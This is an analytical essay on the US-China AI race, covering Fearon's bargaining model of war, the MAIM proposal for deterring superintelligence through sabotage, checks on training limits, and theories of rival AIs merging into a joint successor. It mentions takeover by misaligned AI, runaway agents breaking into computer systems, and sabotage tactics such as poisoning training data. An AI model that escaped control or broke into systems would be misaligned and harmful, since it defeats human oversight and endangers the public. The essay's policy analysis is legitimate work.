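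Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing is against a country's own interest even if it wins. They list several ways that AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm, including a takeover by misaligned AI, its use by a would-be dictator, and a preventive war. Haste makes most of these dangers worse. The dangers also rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. For example, five independent dangers with a 5% chance each would give a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe.

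They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues against giving up safety rules for speed, because leads in AI fade within months. He cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages measure ability poorly, but the average lag of seven months supports the same point, at least until AI does most of the leader's research.

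Much of the dispute is about whether the rival will race regardless of what the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think no country can be certain of that, and that each country's choice influences the other's. Chinese officials' response to the American system Mythos supports this argument, since the officials pressed companies to match it. Z.ai's plans for self-improving AI count against the argument, because the company might continue even if American developers stopped.

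Lifland proposes testing whether China would agree to a joint slowdown. The United States would pause AI research, partly to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. The attempt would use up part of the American lead, and American officials would need a way to tell whether Chinese developers had really stopped.

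## Sabotage, preventive attack and the ways to avoid them

A state that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong may prefer to attack while it still can. Since 2025, strategists have debated whether the threat of sabotage could stop any country from trying to build superintelligence. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but have not agreed to any limits.

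### Why states fight when both could do better

War destroys lives and property, so two states that fight could nearly always have divided the prize peacefully and both come out ahead. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to do so. Suppose that states A and B dispute something with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A then expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A settlement that gives A a share *x* is better than war for both sides if

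*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

If side A has a 70% chance of winning and each side would lose 10% of what is at stake by fighting, both prefer a deal that gives A between 60% and 80% to war. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still miss it. The first is that each side knows its own strength better than its opponent does, and has an incentive to bluff. Sometimes a side can't prove its strength without losing it. If a government that has secretly broken into its rival's military networks reveals this, the rival will close the hole.

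The other reason is that no court can hold a state to its promises. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong enough to demand more, it has no reason to keep its word. Two AIs bargaining with each other would face the same problem.

### When waiting costs more than war

Suppose that A is about to become much weaker. If A fights now, it has the same 70% chance of winning and the same costs. The result is permanent, so A can expect 0.6 in this period and every later one. If A waits, its chance of winning falls to 20%. B would then concede at most 0.3 in each period, because it could get 0.7 by fighting. Today, B can offer A at most the whole prize, worth 1.

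Over *T* periods, A gets at most 1 + 0.3(*T* − 1) by waiting and 0.6*T* by fighting now.

| Periods | Most A can get by waiting | What A expects from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Government A can accept a deal if it looks only two periods ahead, but not if it looks ten periods ahead, even if B gives up everything today. B also wants to avoid the war and would promise A more than 0.6 in every later period, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

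A gradual decline is much less dangerous. Suppose that what A could expect from war fell by only 0.03 a period. If A accepted the whole prize today, it could still fight in the next period and expect 0.57 in each of the nine periods left. Including today's prize, A would expect a total of 6.13, compared with 6 from fighting now. B can therefore offer A enough to prevent a war when the decline is small, but not when A faces a sudden collapse.

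A government also has to judge how likely the shift is. Suppose A now receives 0.7 a period and will keep receiving it unless the shift comes. Over ten periods, waiting is worth 7 without the shift and 3.4 with it. War is worth 6, so it is the better choice only if A thinks the chance of the shift is above about 28%.

For two nuclear powers, an expected payoff of 0.6 from war is far too high. If an all-out war would leave the attacker with nothing, almost no loss of influence could justify starting one. Limited attacks are more tempting, because a state might think it worthwhile to wreck a few data centres if that would stop its rival's rise without setting off a wider war.

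### Whether an AI lead could be that large

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe two degrees of military advantage that AI might give a state. With the lesser, the state could overwhelm rivals by conventional means, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure in a single attack, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still protect them from complete defeat. With the greater, which they call a strategic monopoly, nuclear weapons would no longer protect any other state.

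Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that rivals could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after an AI-enabled first strike. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon for the similar view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's schemes. The arithmetic supports this. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would be left. A defence that stopped each of those with 90% probability would have only about a 4% chance of stopping them all, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently. But a cyberattack that cut Chinese leaders off from their forces could disable every missile at once, and nobody outside a few governments knows how realistic that is.

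The United States' current half-year lead in model quality is nowhere near a strategic monopoly, but it could become one if AI took over AI research and the leader's progress sped up. Much of the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) rests on this possibility. Even if nuclear deterrence would survive, Chinese or Russian leaders might not be sure of it, and they would decide whether to attack based on their fears.

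States that considered preventive attacks on nuclear rivals have mostly decided against them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could answer with nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be much riskier because both countries have nuclear weapons.

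### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells weapons to Taiwan and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Most of the factories where TSMC makes the world's best AI chips are in Taiwan, separated from mainland China by a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point.

If the Chinese government thought it was losing the AI contest, it could slow American developers by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off most of their supply of new chips without an attack on the United States. Chinese developers would lose less, because American export controls already keep them from buying the best chips freely. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

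A blockade would not affect the millions of chips already in American data centres, so a project close to superintelligence could carry on. Chinese leaders hoping to stop one by blockading Taiwan would have to act early, before they knew whether the danger was real. Their leverage is also shrinking, because TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more of its chips at home, which would protect American developers from a blockade but also give China a reason to act before the new factories were ready.

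A compromise over Taiwan is hard for the same reason. In Fearon's example, B can avoid war by handing over part of the prize. But if the United States let China take control of Taiwan's chip factories, the concession would itself shift the balance of power toward China and let it demand more.

AI is one of many considerations in whether China would attack Taiwan, and probably not the main one. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and Chinese manufacturers depend on less advanced Taiwanese chips. An invasion would endanger most of China's foreign trade and could lead to nuclear war. Fear of an American lead in AI would make an attack somewhat more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

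### How mutual sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his two co-authors call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each would be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

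The argument is that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not it would keep control of it. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore don't have to work out which outcome is more likely.

The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

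Each state would spy on the other's developers to detect such a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think that in most companies a spy needs only one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or in the workplace messaging program Slack. If spying revealed a serious bid for dominance, the rival would respond in stages.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages, breaking into personal devices, watching facilities |
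| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, openly disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage could be especially hard to spot because training runs often turn out worse than their developers hoped, so a company might blame a sabotaged run on bad luck. Stealing a rival's model weights also counts as sabotage here because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

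Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that keeping the stand-off stable would take effort. Both sides would have to know the stages of escalation and believe that the other was ready to use them. They would also have to leave their data centres vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their cities in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences. The paper recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and developing better cyberweapons, so that states would not need to use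 missiles. It also recommends keeping large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might ignore the threat. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs an ordinary chatbot.

In Fearon's terms, the ability to sabotage substitutes for a credible promise. B cannot credibly promise to be generous once it has superintelligence, but if A can always disable B's project, B never gets superintelligence and A has no reason to start a war.

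### Seeing a bid for dominance, and agreeing what counts as one

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterring rivals by threatening sabotage fails if states can't see what those rivals are doing. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, which makes it harder to monitor, and a breakthrough might come too fast for any spy agency to report it. Each side would also have good reason to spread false information about its own progress.

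AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. American analysts might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and recommend sabotage, or they might overlook a real bid. If each side feared that the other was about to make either mistake, it would have a reason to strike first.

Real bids for dominance are rare, so false alarms would probably outnumber correct ones. Suppose that analysts examine 1,000 suspicious projects, of which ten are real bids. If they recognise nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of the other 990, they raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any test that is only fairly accurate has this problem when real bids are rare.

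Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that openness and clear stages of escalation would reduce the danger. They are right that the United States and China would spy on each other anyway, but a government that has adopted sabotage as policy and prepared the weapons is more likely to act on a mistaken report than one that has not. Their answer works only if inspections come first, and neither country has proposed any.

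A related objection is that nobody has said which AI developments would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A developer could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. They also note that the world regards training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. This would have to change before the threat of attack became believable.

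Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly cross the line. They add that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They expect the world's view of what is normal to change once governments understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

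This reply is only partly convincing. A national blackout is obvious, but the automation of research is gradual and happens inside companies. AI already does part of the research at the leading laboratories, and outsiders would struggle to identify the month in which human researchers stopped mattering to the work. The power grid example is also weak evidence, since a rival may have left the grid alone for other reasons.

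David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it lasts months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if it turned out to be shorter. An earlier line would be safer, but it would forbid more of what companies do today, so governments would find it harder to accept.

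### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

A developer can rebuild a bombed data centre, and if it has copies of its weights elsewhere, it can move the work to other chips. Wildeford and Delaney expect attacks to become less effective as engineers learn to spread one training run over several sites. A state might also bury its most important data centres despite the cost.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a more basic objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja report it, a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so it might as well defy it. Abecassis likewise thinks that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to deter it.

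A rough calculation suggests that the threat of sabotage deters less than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Suppose that success would be worth 20 times what the project costs, and that losing the project is the only penalty. Going ahead is then worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. Nuclear retaliation is a stronger deterrent because the attacker loses far more than the weapons it used.

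Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. Its rivals could push it towards safer methods by directing their threats at the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, they would at least know its intentions.

Much of this concedes the objection, since a threat that slows a project has not prevented it. But delay is still useful because, in Fearon's model, a slow decline is much easier to settle peacefully than a sudden one. Sabotage that stretched a one-year leap over five years could therefore make war less likely, provided it did not start a war itself.

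### The risk of escalation

The victim of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who considered disabling an American project would have to take that seriously, and might decide that the risk of American dominance was the lesser evil, which would make their threat of sabotage empty. Wildeford and Delaney also describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would protect its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

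Rehman and his co-authors also object that a threat to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, and that other states may resist it in self-defence. That argument may persuade a government that feels threatened, but escalation depends on the reaction of the government whose data centres are attacked, and it won't be persuaded.

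Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the complaint that victims of AI-assisted attacks may not know whom to blame. Mutual assured destruction requires a state to know who attacked it, but sabotage can stop a project without anyone learning who did it. This conflicts with their proposal that early, mild attacks act as warnings, because a developer that blames a failed training run on faulty chips has not received a warning. If the attack is obvious enough to serve as one, the victim will also be under pressure to respond.

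Escalation is the most serious objection to MAIM, because a mistake could kill millions of people. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race to superintelligence would also be dangerous without MAIM. They think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. MAIM describes fairly well what frightened governments could do to each other, but whether knowing this would keep them calm is a guess. The hacking campaigns that investigators have linked to China stole information, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project.

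### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is just the administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both points, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

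The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country by itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

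Neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to handle the messages. Google's four-month delay in disclosing its models' break-ins shows why the reporting rules matter.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Three days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent has been more specific about topics, mentioning AI agents that nobody can control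 and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.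 Bessent did not say whether an officer would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer promise that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

It is not publicly known whether the dialogue met in November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had taken place or been postponed. According to 聯合新聞網, the original understanding was to meet in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would still be consistent with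 it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or rare minerals could end the dialogue.

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If a runaway American agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that nobody had ordered an attack. If they believed the caller, that would address Fearon's problem of private information, but it would not fix the inability to commit, because neither side has promised to hold back and neither could check whether the other was doing so.

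### What checking a limit on AI training would need

Inspectors can only enforce a limit they can measure, and the usual proposal is to measure the number of calculations in a training run. A treaty could forbid runs above a set number. California's law, for example, uses a threshold of this kind to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4.

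The inspectors would then need to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a licence for every sale or transfer of advanced chips, sealed cameras in data centres, and proof of destruction when a chip wears out. Chips could also report their location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can travel faster, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within that time must be less than 150 kilometres away. This is accurate enough to show which country the chip is in, if nobody has tampered with it.

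Checking known chips is fairly easy. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that was involved. Finding missing chips is much harder. About 29,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world's stock, could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of top speed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to reveal undeclared data centres, but one of this size would use about as much power as a large factory and could look like an ordinary warehouse.

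Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets, since neither country would let the other copy its best methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the owner had kept to the agreement. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust that AI.

Even a perfect limit on training could miss an intelligence recursion, because AI systems that do research spend much of their time running as finished models, which uses chips in the same way as answering customers' questions. To catch one, inspectors would have to know what a company's own models were working on as well as how many operations it had spent on training. They would also have to find out early enough for the other country to respond. If a violation takes 100 days to produce an advantage, detecting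 it within 30 days is tolerable, but if detection takes 120 days, a nervous government must again choose between trusting its rival and sabotaging the project.

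## The argument that rival AIs would merge

Two rival AIs might do better by building a joint successor than by fighting or enforcing a treaty indefinitely. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this argument in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about superintelligence, and economists had already worked out much of the mathematics behind it. The mathematics is sound, but no AI has merged with another in this way, and the rest of the argument is conjecture. The argument is also limited, because an AI that could win a war quickly and with few losses has little reason to share.

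### Trading or merging

Dai started with companies. Two companies can cooperate by trading, but they have to bargain over each deal and enforce the contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids much of this, but the merged company's managers and employees have interests of their own, so the owners must supervise them for as long as the company exists. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

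Dai thought that AIs could merge without the agency costs. Each AI would have a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the AI prefers. It would choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Two such AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. They would have to check its design only once, during construction. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, presumably because the builders can observe the whole construction.

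If merging is that easy, AIs should keep doing it until only one is left. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton. AIs that could not hand over to a successor might rewrite their own goals to match a common utility function, but they would need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop when two groups remained, since nobody would be left to act as the third party. An American and a Chinese AI that had each absorbed its domestic competitors would be in that position, and would have to build a successor that both could inspect.

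### Handing over without being cheated

Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, sketched how the handover could work. The two AIs agree on a design, build the joint AI at a site that both monitor, and transfer their resources to it gradually. Then both original AIs shut down. Slepnev argued that neither has to prove its honesty if they arrange the process so that any deviation helps the other side.

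Transferring resources gradually limits how much an AI can gain by cheating. If the AIs take turns handing over 1% of their resources, one that stops halfway is ahead by at most one instalment. At the final shutdown, each AI would prefer the other to go first, but neither can keep running once it has given up its chips.

Other forum contributors suggested an extra safeguard. The two AIs could program their successor to pursue the joint goals only once both had handed over their assets. If only one had done so, the successor would behave exactly as that AI would have. Neither AI would then lose anything by going first.

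An AI with a secret weapon has a harder problem, since showing the weapon to its rival might make the weapon useless. Slepnev answered that the rival could commit in advance to giving that AI a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the weapon. A critic replied that even mentioning a secret advantage reveals something, and that a trustworthy check might need a neutral system with access to both sides' secrets, which would already be close to a merger.

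If the handover worked, neither AI would still be able to break its promise, which would remove the problem Fearon identified with promises between states.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the idea better known under the name "values handshake" in an April 2018 essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) also released as audio. The essay was half a joke for Passover and April Fools' Day, and most of it concerns superintelligences in other universes. In its basic case, one AI wants to turn everything into paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

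Alexander saw two advantages in merging over a treaty that divides the territory. First, a merged AI can put each resource to its best use. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker each have half of the world's iron mines and half of its copper mines. The paperclip maker gets three times as much out of an iron mine as out of a copper mine, and the reverse is true for the thumbtack maker. Using all the iron for paperclips and all the copper for thumbtacks would raise the output of each product by half. Separate AIs could get the same result by swapping mines, but they would have to negotiate and enforce the swap. Second, a merged AI would present a united front to any third party that threatened it.

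### Why the joint AI would maximise a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a joint decision-maker must use a weighted average like Dai's if two conditions hold. The first is that the joint AI and both of its founders maximise expected utility, using the same probabilities. The second, which economists call the Pareto condition, is that if both founders consider one prospect at least as good as another, the joint AI does too, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the joint AI.

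Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) proves the result for two people by comparing coin tosses, and the same steps work for two AIs, A and B. Each AI's utility runs on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. *U*(*a*, *b*) is the joint AI's utility when A gets utility *a* and B gets utility *b*, with *U*(0, 0) set to 0.

Suppose that a coin toss gives A utility *a* and B utility *b* on heads, and gives both of them 0 on tails. A different toss gives *a* to A and 0 to B on heads, and 0 to A and *b* to B on tails. Under either toss, A has an even chance of *a* and B has an even chance of *b*, so neither AI minds which toss they use. The joint AI must therefore be indifferent as well:

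½*U*(*a*, *b*) + ½*U*(0, 0) = ½*U*(*a*, 0) + ½*U*(0, *b*).

Since *U*(0, 0) is 0, it follows that *U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*). When B gets 0 whatever happens, the joint AI has to rank prospects as A does, so *U*(*a*, 0) is *a* multiplied by some constant. The same is true of B, which gives

*U* = *w*_A *a* + *w*_B *b*,

where *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two AIs.

A joint AI that followed another rule would sometimes reject an option that both founders preferred. Suppose it always tried to make the worse-off founder as well off as possible. It has to choose between giving each founder 0.4 for certain and tossing a coin that gives one founder 1 and the other 0. The toss always leaves one founder with 0, so the AI would choose the certain 0.4. Both founders would prefer the toss, because it is worth 0.5 to each of them. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what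 it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that serves all of humanity, uses this kind of conflict to argue against adding any separate term for equality.

The result holds approximately even if the Pareto condition is not met exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a joint utility function violates the condition by no more than a small amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount. If two AIs built a successor that slightly violated the condition, its utility function would still be close to a weighted sum of theirs.

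Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each party's utility should get. They propose scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and adding the results, which treats all parties alike. That may suit a government choosing for its citizens, but an AI that expects to win a war will want more than equal treatment, so rival AIs would have to bargain over the weights.

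### Dividing what a war would destroy

Suppose that A would win a war against B with probability 0.7, that the winner would take everything, and that the fighting would destroy a fifth of all resources. A can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the present total from war, and B can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they don't fight, they have all of it to share. By the same reasoning as in Fearon's model, both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76 than fight.

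Peace saves 0.2. If the AIs divide this saving equally, each gets 0.1 more than it expected from war, so A ends up with 0.66 and B with 0.34. The mathematician John Nash proposed a well-known rule that leads to the same split. It maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, in this case

(*x* − 0.56)(0.76 − *x*),

where *x* is A's share. The product is largest at 0.66.

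Alexander's rule, under which each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning, would give A 0.70 instead. This is also inside the acceptable range, so neither AI could call it worse than war. The two rules differ because equal division of the saving favours the weaker side. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of resources that war would destroy, equal division gives A

*p* − *d*(*p* − ½).

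If a war would destroy everything, it would leave the two AIs equally badly off, so they would agree to an even split. The theory doesn't require them to choose one rule over another, and because the choice affects 4% of the world's resources, they might disagree about it for some time.

### From a split to a set of weights

Once the AIs have agreed on 0.66 and 0.34, they need a utility function that makes their successor divide the resources that way. How easy this is depends on how much each AI values additional resources when it already has a lot.

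Suppose each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, so that every doubling is worth the same amount. Additional resources then matter less and less as an AI grows richer. With weights of 0.66 and 0.34, the joint AI maximises

0.66 log *x* + 0.34 log(1 − *x*).

It does best where giving A slightly more would raise A's weighted utility by as much as it would lower B's, which means that 0.66/*x* = 0.34/(1 − *x*). The solution is *x* = 0.66. With logarithmic utilities, each party's share equals its weight.

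Such AIs would fear war more than the example assumes. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with exactly this utility function would accept any share, however small, rather than risk losing everything. The limits of 0.56 and 0.76 are right for AIs that care only about the expected amount they receive, or for a war certain to end in a partition on those terms.

Now suppose that utility is linear, so that an AI always values another factory as much as it valued its first. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might be like this. With the same weights, the joint AI maximises

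0.66*x* + 0.34(1 − *x*) = 0.34 + 0.32*x*.

This keeps rising with *x*, so the joint AI gives everything to A. B would refuse to merge, because it would have got 0.24 from war. Equal weights don't help either, because the sum is then 0.5 whatever the split, and the joint AI has no reason to prefer 0.66 to any other number.

Dai found a sharper version of the problem within two months and described it in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI is satisfied only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60% becomes staples. Dividing the universe in half satisfies neither. A joint AI that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the other goal could predict this and would refuse to merge.

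In the discussion below the post on Harsanyi's theorem, one contributor supposed that each AI had a 30% chance of winning a war. Both would then accept a fair coin toss for complete success, since it would give each a much better chance. But an agent that maximises expected utility can never rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that is irrational under standard theory.

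Slepnev proposed tossing the coin before the joint AI exists. In the linear example, the AIs would build a successor with A's goals with probability 0.66 or one with B's goals with probability 0.34. The successor is then perfectly rational, and on average each founder gets what it bargained for. However, both founders have to honour the result of the lottery, even though one of them will have lost completely.

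Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests another solution, which is to curve the utility functions very slightly so that additional resources are worth a little less to a founder that already has many. If each founder's utility is *x* − 0.01*x*² of its share *x*, weights of about 0.502 and 0.498 produce the 0.66 split. The split is so sensitive to the weights that 0.51 and 0.49 would give everything to A, so B would have to check the successor's design extremely carefully.

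### AIs that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on probabilities. An American and a Chinese AI might disagree because they learned from different data, and that would change what a good merger looks like.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will see a cake and either divide it equally or give it all to one of them. For each of them, half a cake is worth 20 and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

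If the robot always divides the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the colour-based policy in advance, although one of them will end up with nothing. A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights cannot follow that policy, because it always divides the cake if the weights are fairly equal and always gives the whole cake to the same person if they are very unequal.

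Critch and Russell proved that when the parties hold different beliefs, the weights have to change as the joint AI learns about the world, or the parties will miss a policy that both would have preferred at the outset. After the joint AI has made observations *o*, the weight of party *i* must be proportional to

*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*o*),

where *w*ᵢ is its original weight and *P*ᵢ(*o*) is the probability that its original beliefs gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight rises to 90% and Bob's falls to 10%. The joint AI must also use each party's own beliefs, updated on what it has seen, to judge how well an action serves that party. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never move and Harsanyi's formula returns.

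The weights can shift drastically. Suppose that A gives a 60% chance to each of ten separate events and B gives each of them 40%. If all ten happen, each one multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5, so weights that started equal end at about 98% for A and 2% for B. B would have agreed to this because it expected most of the events not to happen. Critch and Russell compare the process to settling a bet, and warn that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after the bet is settled. A joint AI that already holds all the assets would not need the loser's continued consent.

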